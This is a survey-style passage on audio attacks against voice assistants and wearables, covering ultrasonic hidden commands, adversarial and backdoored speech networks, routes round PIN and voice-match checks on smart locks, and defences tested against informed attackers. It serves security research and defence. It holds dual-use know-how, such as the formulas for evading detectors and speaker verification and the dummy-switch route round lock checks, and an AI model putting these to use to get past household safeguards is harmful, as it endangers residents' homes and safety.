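Wearables with microphones can also pick up an attacker's voice commands, as the Apple Watch did in DolphinAttack. Smart glasses can respond to the wrong person, as Meta's did during a company demonstration. Any wearable assistant that uses a language model could in principle follow injected instructions.

In *EchoAttack*, Li, Cao and Li (2023) used earbuds to send hidden commands to the connected phone. A phone in a bag or pocket is hard to reach with ultrasound, but an earbud's microphone is exposed. The earbud picks up the command and sends it to the phone over Bluetooth. According to unwire.hk (2023), the attack worked in 88.1% of attempts on average across six products, including two generations of AirPods, Google's Pixel Buds and Bose headphones. The researchers tested it in a study area, at a bus stop, in a gym and in a corridor.

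The attacker needs a custom array of ultrasonic loudspeakers and must stay within Bluetooth range. The system estimates how much ultrasound will weaken along different paths and chooses the best one. It also monitors the radio traffic between earbud and phone to judge whether a command has worked, so the attacker doesn't have to hear the reply. The wearer would probably hear the reply, because the assistant answers directly into the ear, but a command that takes effect first, such as one that unlocks a door, could still do harm.

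### Making a speech-cleaning network produce gibberish

Speech enhancement uses neural networks that take in noisy speech and produce a new recording that should contain only the voice. Phone and video calls already use such networks, and researchers are developing them for earbuds and hearing aids. If an attack makes the network produce the wrong output, the wearer hears the error, whereas a person near an attacked speech recogniser still hears the original sound.

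Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four open-source networks. They searched for a perturbation that minimises

STOI(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

where *x* is the speech the network receives, *f* the network, *δ* the perturbation and *y* the clean speech. STOI is a standard measure that estimates how intelligible one recording is by comparing it with another. After each step of the search, the team reduced any part of the perturbation that came within 12 dB of the level at which the speech would no longer mask it.

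The team avoided the simpler approach of maximising the squared difference between output and clean speech, because delaying a recording by a few milliseconds makes that difference very large but leaves every word clear. In practice, attacks using this approach often just made the network leave the noise in.

An attacker could make all four networks produce output less intelligible than the noisy speech they received, even when there was almost no background noise. Full-SubNet+ resisted better than the others because the gradients the attacker uses became too large to compute with reliably. The researchers expect attackers to find a way round this.

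Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers also took part in listening tests of three of the networks. They understood the altered speech reasonably well before it entered the network, but almost none of what came out. When asked to tell altered speech from the original, they were right 59% of the time, which was not statistically significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, though some listeners did much better than others.

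The attack also worked on three networks in simulated rooms, but only when the researchers allowed a louder perturbation, which caused slight crackling. Real loudspeakers and microphones distort sound in ways that the simulation left out.

The main obstacle for an attacker is time, because each perturbation took about an hour to compute and worked for only one recording of up to ten seconds. A single perturbation designed to work on any speech caused only minor damage. Perturbations made for one network also failed on others, and transferred only weakly between versions of the same network. An attacker would therefore need the exact network in the victim's device and would have to know in advance what someone was going to say. A recorded evacuation message is more vulnerable than a conversation because it is the same every time.

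### Changing the words

In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) tried to make a speech enhancement network output a different sentence from the one spoken. They give a hearing aid as an example of a possible target. Their attack minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a recording of the attacker's sentence, while hiding the perturbation it adds under the original speech.

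They tested it on 100 pairs of recordings and transcribed the results with Whisper, a speech recogniser. The table shows Whisper's error rate on the attacker's sentence for a network that directly predicts clean speech. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts added words.

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|
| 5.6 dB | 17% |
| 12.9 dB | 20% |
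| 21.2 dB | 45% |
| 32.5 dB | 117% |

The attack was therefore effective only with a fairly strong perturbation, and the team ran no listening test of whether people would notice it. Results from Schwarzer and colleagues also call for caution, because some of their attempts to insert a sentence succeeded according to computed measures, but the researchers could barely hear the inserted sentence when they listened.

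Diffusion networks were harder to attack. They start with noisy speech, add random noise and clean the result in many small steps, adding more random noise along the way, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will do. At the same setting, the attack's error rate was 20% on the direct network and 80% on a diffusion network, where the perturbation was also louder. With no limits on loudness, the error rate on the diffusion network was 47%. It fell to 27% when the researchers also fixed the random noise in advance, which confirms that randomness was part of the protection.

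This protection may be hard to run on an earbud. *Trigger Sound Suppression for Misophonia* (2026) cites wearable systems that process sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds. The diffusion network in Makarov and colleagues' tests took 25 steps, and using fewer made it easier to attack.

### A network that falls silent when speech is clear

An attacker who can alter training data doesn't need to play any sound later. *Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) presents a backdoor that makes a speech-cleaning network output silence when it receives clean speech. Normal training pairs noisy speech with the same speech without noise. The attacker replaces a tenth of these pairs with clean speech matched to silence, and the network still learns to clean up noisy speech.

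Across four networks and two sets of recordings, at least 99.2% of clean recordings produced silence. The quality of denoised speech fell by at most 2.2% on a standard scale. In most tests, further training on unaltered recordings did little to remove the backdoor.

The team also recorded 60 people's voices with a phone in a quiet room. One network silenced all 60 voices and another silenced 58, which shows that ordinary speech can activate the backdoor. However, the team did not run the networks in an earbud or hearing aid.

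A hearing aid with this fault would work in a busy café but fail in a quiet bedroom. The maker would probably notice before selling it, since speech in a quiet room is an obvious test. A backdoor triggered only by rarer conditions would be harder to find.

### What a wearer could miss or mishear

The studies of speech enhancement differ in what they attacked and how, but none of the three tested a wearable device.

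| Study | What the wearer would hear | Attacker needs | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Gibberish | The network's parameters and the speech in advance | Simulated rooms |
| Makarov and colleagues | A different sentence | The network's parameters and the speech in advance | Audio files |
| Zhou and colleagues | Silence, or a fixed phrase | Access to training data | Voices recorded on a phone |

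How much a wearer would miss depends on how much outside sound still reaches the ear. Some experimental earbuds cancel all the sound around the wearer, then play back only the sounds that a neural network selects. *Trigger Sound Suppression for Misophonia* describes using this design to remove sounds such as chewing for people who find them distressing. If the network wrongly removed a car horn or a shouted warning, the wearer might hear almost nothing of it. Someone with mild hearing loss and loosely fitting hearing aids would still hear some of the original sound.

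A wearer who hears gibberish at least knows that something is wrong, and can take the earbud out or ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Someone with severe hearing loss may have no better way to listen, but would still know that somebody had spoken, whereas a wearer who hears only silence gets no such warning. A natural-sounding change to a sentence, such as reversing an instruction about medicine, could be worse still, but the evidence that attackers can do this is the weakest of the three.

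## Smart locks and appliances after a command is accepted

After an assistant recognises "unlock the front door", the door usually stays locked until someone speaks a PIN or confirms the request on a phone. Heating, ovens and plugs rarely have such a check, so the harm a hidden command can do through them depends mostly on the appliance and on who is at home.

### What assistants require before unlocking a door

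Alexa has been able to unlock Schlage's smart locks since May 2018, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks* (2018). The feature is off by default. To turn it on, the owner has to log in to the Alexa app and choose a four-digit PIN, which Alexa asks for before it unlocks the door (Schlage, 2023). After three wrong PINs, Alexa turns the feature off, and the owner has to log in again to restore it. Consumer Reports describes the same rules.

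According to Amazon's instructions for device makers, updated in September 2026, customers still can't unlock a device by default. The instructions don't mention the PIN, so the evidence for the PIN rule comes from lock makers. Schlage's account predates Alexa+.

Google designed its older Assistant so that the lock maker checks the PIN. The Assistant sends the unlock request to the maker's cloud, which refuses it and replies that it needs a PIN. The Assistant then asks the user for the PIN and resends the request with it. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires this PIN check for certification of unlocking any lock, opening doors, garages, gates and windows, and disarming alarms. It lets makers decide how many wrong PINs to allow. Locking a door requires at most a yes-or-no confirmation.

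Google's newer assistants are more restrictive. According to Google, the Gemini phone app can't unlock a door or do anything else on a security device that needs a PIN, and sends the user to the Google Home app instead. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist told ElPell the same about garage doors and suggested switching back to the older Assistant.

Whether speakers accept these commands is less clear. The lock maker Nuki says that Google Home currently accepts neither locking nor unlocking by voice because of the switch to Gemini, although its instructions still list both commands as examples. According to eufy's guide *How do I connect my Matter devices to Google Home?*, eufy locks accept voice locking but not unlocking. A household that has moved to Gemini for Home may therefore have lost voice unlocking altogether, in which case an attacker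 could not use it to unlock the door.

Anyone who asks an Apple HomePod to unlock a door has to confirm with a face, fingerprint or passcode on an Apple device, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. The more recent *Apple Home Feature Guide* from eufy says that the iPhone must be unlocked first and that eufy's lock doesn't support unlocking through a HomePod. The check may not always work. On a MacRumors forum, StumpyBloke reported that HomePods unlocked the front door while the phone was locked, but another user who tried it was told to continue on a phone or tablet.

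| Assistant | Unlocking by voice | Locking by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Off by default, then a spoken PIN with three tries | Usually no PIN |
| Older Google Assistant | Spoken PIN | At most a yes or no |
| Gemini | Not in the phone app, and apparently not on speakers | Lock makers disagree |
| Siri | Requires confirmation on an Apple device, or an unlocked iPhone | Usually no confirmation |

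Some makers don't allow voice unlocking through any assistant they support. SimpliSafe cites security as the reason in *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate to my Smart Lock?* and tells customers to use the app or a keypad, or to unlock the door by hand. SwitchBot allows unlocking with a PIN through Alexa and Google, but Siri Shortcuts can only lock the door.

An attacker can still abuse the locking command, for instance to shut out a resident who has stepped outside without a key or phone. This is usually a nuisance, but it could be dangerous in freezing weather or if a small child is alone indoors. Locking the door doesn't normally trap anyone inside, because most front-door locks open by hand from the inside.

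### Routines and other ways round the check

A routine is a stored set of actions that a phrase, a time or an event can start. Schlage says customers can include locking and unlocking in Alexa routines, but does not say whether Alexa then asks for the PIN. If Alexa doesn't ask, an attacker needs only the phrase that starts the routine, which may be as easy to guess as "I'm home". A routine triggered by a sound would be even easier to exploit, because the attacker wouldn't need to produce any words.

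Google seems to have closed this route. When a routine contains an action that the Gemini app doesn't support, the app skips it. Google (2026) also announced in January that home automations could arm a security system but not yet disarm one.

Owners sometimes remove the check themselves. A user of Home Assistant, open-source software that connects devices from different makers, explains in *Google does not even ask me for my secure pin?* how to turn off the PIN requirement for each device separately. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry using HomePod?* (2025), an Apple customer asks whether "dummy switches" could open the garage without a phone. The assistant would operate what looks like an ordinary switch, and an automation would then open the door. Google's rule could fail in the same way because it applies to devices registered as doors or garages,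 so a garage opener registered as a plain switch would not need a PIN.

### Guessing a PIN and replaying one

Suppose a hidden command wakes the speaker in 90% of attempts and the assistant then recognises it in 90% of those. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN can make three guesses out of 10,000 possible numbers:

0.9 × 0.9 × 3/10,000 = 0.000243, or about 1 in 4,000

Both 90% figures favor the attacker, since most of the altered recordings that Wang and colleagues played to commercial assistants in 2023 failed. The calculation also assumes that the owner has turned on voice unlocking and that Alexa hears every digit correctly. A six-digit PIN, as in Google's example, would reduce the chance of success with three guesses to about 1 in 400,000.

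The three-try limit matters as much as the length of the PIN, because without it an attacker with access to an empty house could try all 10,000 numbers. If the attacker uses up the three guesses, the owner later finds that voice unlocking no longer works.

However, people don't choose PINs at random. If one household in ten used one of the three most popular PINs, an attacker who guessed those three would succeed in about 8% of homes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Consumer Reports' head of privacy and security testing warns against easy choices such as 1-1-1-1.

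The greater weakness is that the owner has to say the PIN aloud. A guest or anyone near an open window can overhear it, and a camera or a phone with a malicious app can record it. For an attacker who has recorded the PIN, the last factor rises from 0.0003 to nearly 1, and the chance of success rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 81%. If the assistant recognises the replayed PIN only 90% of the time, the chance is 73%. The alarm maker Abode says that Amazon recommends a new PIN every 90 days, but a recording would still work until the next change, which could be 89 days later.

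Alexa's request for the PIN also reveals the attack to anyone at home. Ultrasound or a laser can deliver the command and the PIN inaudibly, but the speaker plays the request aloud unless the attacker has first turned down the volume.

### How voice matching works and how attackers defeat it

A voice check could in principle stop a stranger who knows the PIN. Speaker verification turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares it with a list stored when the owner set up the feature. A common measure is the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

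similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The closest possible match scores 1. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Real lists have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. The owner's stored list is (0.80, 0.60) and the threshold is 0.85. When the owner speaks with a cold, the new list is (0.60, 0.80), which scores 0.96 and passes. A stranger's list of (0.96, −0.28) scores 0.60, so the system rejects it.

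The stranger can attack this check by playing a recording of the owner, or a synthetic copy, whose list will naturally be close to the stored one. Alternatively, the stranger can use an adversarial perturbation that moves the list without making the voice sound like the owner's to a person. With *g* as the network that produces the list, the attacker looks for the perturbation *δ* that minimises

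1 − similarity(*g*(*x* + *δ*), *b*) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖²

If the perturbation changes the stranger's list to (0.96, 0.28), the score rises from 0.60 to 0.94 and the system accepts the stranger as the owner. The attacker doesn't need the stored list, because they can estimate it well from a recording of the owner.

Adversarial audio and copied voices have both often passed voice matching in recent tests. The codec attack by Bhattacharya and colleagues passed for a chosen speaker in 99.8% of cases, though only with audio files and white-box access. SUAD, the attack through tabletops, woke phone assistants in most attempts with a copy of the owner's voice. Some systems add a second model to detect synthetic speech. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) describes sounds designed to get past both models, with success rates of up to 99% within six attempts. None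 of these studies tested the voice matching on an Echo or a Google speaker, whose thresholds are not public.

### Personalisation or security?

Amazon and Google use voice matching mainly for personalisation, but also for some security decisions. Amazon tells developers in *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill* that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they can't rely on it when they need to know who is speaking. It gives developers a confidence level for each recognised speaker. Levels below 400 mean Alexa identified the person by voice alone, while level 400 means a PIN confirmed the person's identity.

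A voice assistant may carry out a command even if it doesn't recognise the voice. In one of Amazon's examples, a guest called Mary orders a ride through John and Jane's speaker. Alexa doesn't recognise her, so the ride service uses the account John has linked to the household. A stranger could use a hidden command to spend the household's money in the same way, without imitating anyone's voice.

Amazon customers can restrict Alexa shopping orders to recognised voices, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, but the restriction doesn't cover Kindle books, films or payments through Amazon Pay.

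Amazon's rules for cars are stricter. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires either a PIN managed by the car maker, or a recognised voice plus a profile PIN or one-time password. A recording of the owner saying the profile PIN could pass both the voice and PIN checks. A one-time password is safer because replaying it later doesn't work.

Google describes Voice Match as a way to personalise answers, use "Hey Google" and recognise speech in noisy places, and also uses it to protect personal results. Google warns that someone using a voice that resembles the owner's might be able to send an email or view the calendar, and suggests that worried users turn personal results off. Google once let people fully unlock Android phones with a matching voice but later removed this option, according to PhoneArena's *Update rolling out now from Google makes your Android phone a little safer*.

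### Door keys on phones

In November 2026, Google added digital door keys to Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and tickets. The owner can tap a phone against the lock to open it, using the same short-range radio as contactless payment. The lock can also open as the phone approaches, using ultra-wideband, a radio signal suited to measuring distance.

According to Infobae, the keys started as a public preview and work only with locks that support the Matter and Aliro industry standards. The owner has to turn on hands-free unlocking, which initially needs a recent high-end phone such as the Pixel 10 Pro. Schlage offers the same two methods for Apple's phones and watches with its Sense Pro lock.

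No sound can imitate such a key, since neither method uses a microphone. The owner also has less reason to turn on voice unlocking, which would still expose the lock to audio attacks. However, a phone key can work while the screen is locked, so someone who steals the phone may be able to open the door. Google lets owners require the phone to be unlocked first.

### An Echo that obeyed its own loudspeaker

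Most attacks need a loudspeaker near the target. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) used the Echo's own speaker. They found that third- and fourth-generation Echo Dots accepted commands in audio that the devices were playing. The commands were ordinary speech, so anyone in the room would hear them, but an attacker could wait until the house was empty.

The attacker could play the audio by pairing a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth, which required being close to the speaker at least once. The attacker could also do it from anywhere by getting the victim to start a malicious Alexa skill that worked like a radio station.

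An Echo normally turns down its playback once it hears the wake word, so the rest of a self-issued command becomes harder to recognise. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up. On average it doubled the recognition rate, and with it the Echo carried out commands correctly in up to 99% of attempts. Results in people's homes varied with the task:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Buying an item on Amazon | 100% |
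| Controlling smart lights | 93% |
| Changing a linked calendar | 88% |
| Calling a chosen phone number | 73% |

The phone call was probably hardest because every digit had to be right. A second flaw let a skill run for more than an hour without any response from the user, instead of about eight seconds. During that time, the skill could pose as Alexa and collect what people said. In a home with a voice-operated lock, this may be more serious than the false commands, because an owner who believed they were talking to Alexa might say the PIN.

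Amazon rated the problems medium severity. It said it had fixed the flaw that let skills use long silences to keep running, and that it monitors published skills for malicious behaviour. That fix doesn't address playback over Bluetooth. The results predate Alexa+ and don't show whether a 2026 Echo still acts on commands played through its own speaker.

### Garage doors, heating, ovens and plugs

Opening a garage mainly threatens property, especially if an inner door leads into the house. Google's PIN rule covers garages. A closing door could also hit a person or a pet, but for decades US safety rules have required home garage openers to reverse when something is in the way. Serious injury would therefore normally require both an accepted command and a faulty or badly adjusted opener.

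Heating and cooling have weaker protection against false commands. Google doesn't require a PIN to change a thermostat's settings, and requires a spoken confirmation only for air conditioners in Japan. The worst plausible result is that a frail person becomes dangerously cold overnight, or that someone's cooling stops during a heatwave. Most homes take hours to cool down, which gives people time to notice, and many thermostats limit the temperatures they accept. These protections help least when the person can't get up, or has dementia and doesn't recognise the problem.

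In March 2026, Google announced that Gemini for Home could preheat a smart oven by voice. A false command could start a fire if someone had left a tea towel or plastic tray inside. The oven's thermostat limits the temperature, and many models won't start remotely until someone presses a button on the oven to allow it. A hidden command is much more dangerous on ovens without that button. Google excluded ovens from its January list of automated actions, but didn't give safety as the reason.

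A smart plug can be riskier than an oven because the assistant may have no record of what is plugged into it. Turning on a lamp is harmless, but the same command could start a portable heater beside a curtain. A heater with a simple mechanical switch starts heating as soon as the power returns, though many with electronic controls stay off. Turning a plug off can also do harm if it supplies a freezer or, much worse, medical equipment without a battery.

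Google tells customers that home controls in the Gemini app are for convenience only, and that they shouldn't rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop a device could injure someone. The app can still operate heaters and outlets. Since May 2026, Gemini for Home has also accepted a wider range of combined commands, such as setting a timer, starting the vacuum cleaner and playing music in one sentence, so an attacker may have to get past the recogniser only once to operate several devices.

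### Emergency calls, beds and wheelchairs

A false emergency call could send an ambulance or armed police to a home that doesn't need them and delay help for someone else. Phones can call emergency services directly, and the garbled "Call 911" that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2016 sometimes worked on them, but most people would have understood it too. An operator who hears no caller may ring back, and Amazon's paid emergency service connects the customer to an agent before anyone sends help. These human checks make a false dispatch less likely, but they are no use if an attack keeps the assistant from hearing a real call for help.

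Some adjustable beds accept voice commands. An unwanted movement in the night is a nuisance for most people, but someone who can't move without help could slide into a position that makes breathing difficult, or have an arm caught between the frame and a side rail. The motors are slow and stop at fixed limits, so the person usually has time to call out or, if they can reach it, use the hand control. Requiring a button press before the bed moves would prevent the attack, but would make voice control useless to someone who can't press a button.

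A wheelchair is more dangerous because it can carry its user into a road or down stairs. Voice-driven wheelchairs are mostly research prototypes, and ordinary powered chairs use a joystick or another physical control. An attacker could play a false "forward" command or mask the user's "stop". Masking is probably worse because the chair is already moving and the user may have no other quick way to halt it. A low top speed, sensors that detect obstacles and drops, and a stop switch within reach reduce the danger.

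None of the attacks on assistants described so far targeted a bed or a wheelchair, so these consequences are inferences from how the machines work. Voice control is most useful to people who can't operate a device by hand, who are also the least able to correct a false command.

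## Defences and what makers must fix

No published defence stops every audio attack, and few researchers have tested theirs against an attacker who had studied it. Limiting what spoken commands can do is more dependable because it works without recognising the attack. But these limits cause the most difficulty for people who control their homes by voice because they can't use their hands.

The defences below range from the microphone to the appliance, and one can seldom replace another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that some defences reduce one type of attack but remain vulnerable to another.

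### At the microphone

Makers should be able to block ultrasound without affecting most users. According to *CVE-2023-33248*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, authorised people essentially never speak commands at 16 to 22 kHz, yet two generations of Echo Dot accepted a substantial fraction of the commands sent in that range. The filter has to act before the microphone's amplifier, because once the amplifier has squared the signal, the forged command lies in the same frequencies as speech and no filter can separate the two.

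Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, built such a filter as a 3D-printed resin cover with no electronics. It contains small cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency:

frequency = speed of sound ÷ (4 × (depth of cavity + radius of neck))

A cavity 2 mm deep with a neck radius of 1.5 mm would absorb best near 343 ÷ (4 × 0.0035) = 24,500 hertz. On its own, a cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. The team placed them in a row 0.1 mm apart, where they influence each other and each covers a band almost four times as wide. In a simulation, three cavities arranged this way blocked more than 85% of the ultrasound.

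The cover also has a coiled channel that strongly amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz to distort the perturbations in altered recordings. Ning and colleagues argue that many perturbations lie in this range, and that speech remains recognisable without much of it. The resin is opaque, so it also blocks lasers.

On nine phones and speakers, the cover stopped more than 93% of ultrasonic attacks from half a metre and all of them from further away. It stopped over 97% of attacks with altered recordings from 10 cm, and the devices still recognised every genuine test command. The team measured how much laser light got through the cover but did not try to send a command by laser.

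The results for altered recordings are hard to judge because Ning and colleagues take the attacks' normal success rates from earlier studies. One of the five attacks, Devil's Whisper, failed on every assistant Wang and colleagues tried in 2023, so a cover may be credited with stopping an attack that would have failed without it.

Ning and colleagues call their designs bulky, heavy and unattractive. Each microphone in a speaker's ring needs its own cover, and the covers may disable features that use ultrasound to sense gestures or nearby people. The team did not test an attacker who knew the design, but they concede that one who hops between frequencies could defeat it. Electromagnetic interference could also defeat it, because it creates a signal in the circuit without using sound. An ordinary recording of the owner's voice would get through too, because the cover has to let speech in.

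Software can check for traces of ultrasound. A steady carrier may leave a straight line across the spectrogram. But microphones differ. When Ning and colleagues tried one well-known detection method on several phones, one of its measurements varied by 81% between them. The method misclassified an attack as a genuine command on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. A maker could reduce this problem by calibrating the detector for each product, which outside researchers can't easily do.

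Detection may also come after the assistant has carried out the command, and switching off the microphone interrupts the user, according to Liu and colleagues, who developed the SUAD attack through tabletops. Their defence jams the attack by continuously repeating a faint 18 kHz signal through the phone's loudspeaker. This signal has little effect on ordinary speech, but the microphone mixes it with the carrier of an ultrasonic attack. If the carrier is at 21 kHz, mixing shifts the jamming signal to the difference, 3 kHz, where it garbles the forged command.

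The defence blocked over 98% of attempts to wake phones from 50 cm using three ultrasonic attacks, and genuine wake words still worked. The team reports similar results at every carrier frequency it tried. Mixing alone would not explain this for carriers far from 18 kHz, since a 30 kHz carrier would shift the jamming signal only down to 12 kHz, which is above most of the sound in speech.

The phone has to play the jamming signal all the time, and some children and pets may hear it. The signal does not protect against audible recordings, and probably not against lasers, because a laser attack has no ultrasonic carrier for the signal to mix with. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who had recorded the jamming signal and designed a command to survive it.

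### In the signal: checking for a live speaker

Most attacks with audible sound need a loudspeaker, so a device could block them by refusing any command that doesn't come from a living person. Such liveness checks could stop hidden commands, replayed PINs and cloned voices. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a check called ArrayID, first presented in 2022, that uses only the ring of microphones many smart speakers already have.

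A mouth and a loudspeaker push air in different ways, so the sound around them differs slightly. A single microphone struggles to use this difference, because distance and the room also change the sound. ArrayID compares the microphones with each other. For each frequency, it calculates

fingerprint = standard deviation of (log *y*₁, log *y*₂, …, log *y*ₙ)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the strengths of the sound at the *n* microphones. In a simulation of a ring of six microphones with a radius of 5 cm, the spread in their distances from the speaker changed by less than a thousandth of a centimetre as the person moved around. With only two microphones, it ranged from 0 to 7 cm. The fingerprint from a full ring therefore depends mostly on what produced the sound. A small neural network combines it with other features and makes the decision.

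Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on 32,780 recordings of 20 people and 14 loudspeakers. It accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed commands and rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine ones. At that rate, a household that gives 30 commands a day would have one rejected every eight or nine days.

Those figures apply to people whose voices were in the training data. Overall accuracy fell from 99.84% to 92.97% for people the system had never heard, and to 74.53% for one of them. A visitor might therefore have trouble turning on a light. Enrolling takes about 50 commands, or less than three minutes. Accuracy also fell to 86.3% when white noise reached 65 dB, roughly the level of a lively conversation. The check took 0.12 to 0.38 seconds on a desktop computer.

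Meng and colleagues used development boards because commercial speakers don't give researchers the raw sound from each microphone. They also tested a replay attack in which the attacker corrects the recording for the loudspeaker's distortions. ArrayID caught 93% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the loudspeaker. But other researchers had designed that attack to defeat checks that use one microphone. An attacker who knew about ArrayID might use several loudspeakers to imitate the sound around a mouth, which the team did not test.

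A liveness check can't stop a stranger who shouts through the window. It may also fail when an attacker adds sound to a resident's live command. Voice separation addresses that case more directly. A liveness check would also lock out people who use speech-generating devices, because their normal voice comes from a loudspeaker.

### In the model: adversarial training

Engineers can also train a recogniser on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, looks for the parameters *θ* that solve

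min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

The inner part represents the attack and searches, for each recording *x*, for the most damaging perturbation *δ* of size at most *ε*. The outer part represents the defence and adjusts the recogniser to produce the correct text *y* even under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two. Suppose one version of a recogniser has a loss of 0.1 on normal speech and 5 under the worst perturbation, while another has losses of 0.3 and 1.5. Adversarial training would select the second version, although ordinary training would select the first.

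Many companies download a public recogniser such as Whisper, train it further for their own use and keep the result secret. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker can calculate perturbations on the public model and play them to the secret one. The table gives the share of wrong words, averaged over four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic).

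| Further training | Normal recordings | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker does better because it trains the recogniser to resist only certain perturbations. Some are perturbations that work on the public model, which are the ones this attacker can make, and the others are calculated from both models together. Training also penalises the recogniser if a perturbation moves its internal representation of a recording far from the public model's representation of the clean version. The trained recogniser gets about one more word in 40 wrong on normal recordings.

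Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, trains a copy of the defended recogniser on other data and calculates perturbations on the copy. The defence still helped, but much less. The share of wrong words in Polish and Portuguese was 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% when the attacker used only the public model.

All these attacks aimed only to garble the transcript, and the team fed them to the recognisers as files. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a recogniser would still understand a call for help than of whether an attacker could insert the command "unlock the door". Adversarial training also does nothing against a complete command sent by ultrasound or a replayed recording.

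### Testing an attacker who knows the defence

A defence usually tests well against attacks designed before it existed, but it often fails against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the sound to get past that defence. Real attackers can do this because they can buy the product and read the research.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks by varying a neural network's precision, which is the number of digits used to store its numbers. Rounding these numbers hardly affects how a recogniser transcribes normal speech, but it can break a finely tuned perturbation. PVP therefore transcribes each recording at three levels of precision and flags an attack if the transcripts differ by an unusual amount. It needs no extra training and took 0.08 seconds per recording in one test.

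The team then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Instead of minimising the loss at one precision, the attacker minimised

size of *δ* + *c* × average over the three precisions of loss(*f*ₚ(*x* + *δ*), *t*)

where *f*ₚ is the recogniser at precision *p* and *t* the attacker's chosen text. Yakura and Sakuma used the same idea when they averaged over rooms. Every attack succeeded. The table shows detection scores on German recordings, where 1 means that the detector separates attacks from normal speech perfectly and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

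| Detector | Score, ordinary attack | Score, informed attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| DistriBlock, an earlier detector based on the recogniser's uncertainty | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
| Both, with uncertainty measured at each precision | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

PVP was a good detector until attackers knew about it. They could then evade it with a perturbation only 1 to 2 dB louder. The combined detector also failed to recognise these informed attacks, but it forced the attacker to make the perturbation nearly as loud as the speech. People in the room would notice that, but the extra loudness would not hinder an attack on an empty house.

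Many defences still lack such a test. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI lists systems that clean a recording with a diffusion model or compare transcripts from several recognisers. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), compressing the sound with a neural codec stopped almost all the attacks on an audio language model. The researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could design sounds that still work after it.

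Researchers have to attack the whole system to test a defence properly. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a network that cleans a voice recording before a second network checks who is speaking. The simulated attacker works backwards through both networks at once. With one version of the defence, the resulting sounds no longer fooled the voice check once the team removed the cleaning network. An attacker who guesses wrongly about a product's defence may therefore fail, so keeping the defence secret offers some protection, but only until someone works out what it is.

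### At the action

Makers can require the owner to confirm a command on a separate device, such as a phone. An attacker who controls the sound can give the assistant a command but can't press a button on the owner's phone, so the maker doesn't need to know whether the command came from a song, a laser or a technique not yet invented.

Suppose a future attack makes an assistant accept any command every time. If the assistant asks for a spoken "yes" before it opens the garage, the attacker can play that too. A PIN the attacker doesn't know, with a three-try limit, would still stop most attempts. If the owner has to approve the request on a phone, the attack succeeds only when the owner carelessly approves it, for example one time in 50. People who get many such requests a day are more likely to approve one without reading it, so makers should reserve them for actions that matter.

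Knowing the rule gives the attacker little help here, unless the owner has to say the secret aloud and the attacker can record it.

Some limits work without the assistant asking for confirmation, such as a minimum temperature on a thermostat or a start button that must be pressed on an oven. These limits should be built into the appliance because it can't distinguish an attacker's command from a resident's. The maker of a smart plug could ask the owner during set-up what is plugged in, and block voice control if it is a heater.

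Limits on actions, such as confirmation screens, don't help when an attack makes a device miss something, like a smoke alarm or a cry for help. The remedy is a second way to raise the alarm that doesn't depend on the same microphone, such as a connected smoke alarm or a pendant with a button. For motion sensors, makers can also change when the chip takes its measurements.

Confirmation takes most people a few seconds, but a button on a phone is no use to someone who can't move their arms. A spoken PIN is hard for people with unclear speech or poor memory, and a prompt on a screen is hard for many blind people.

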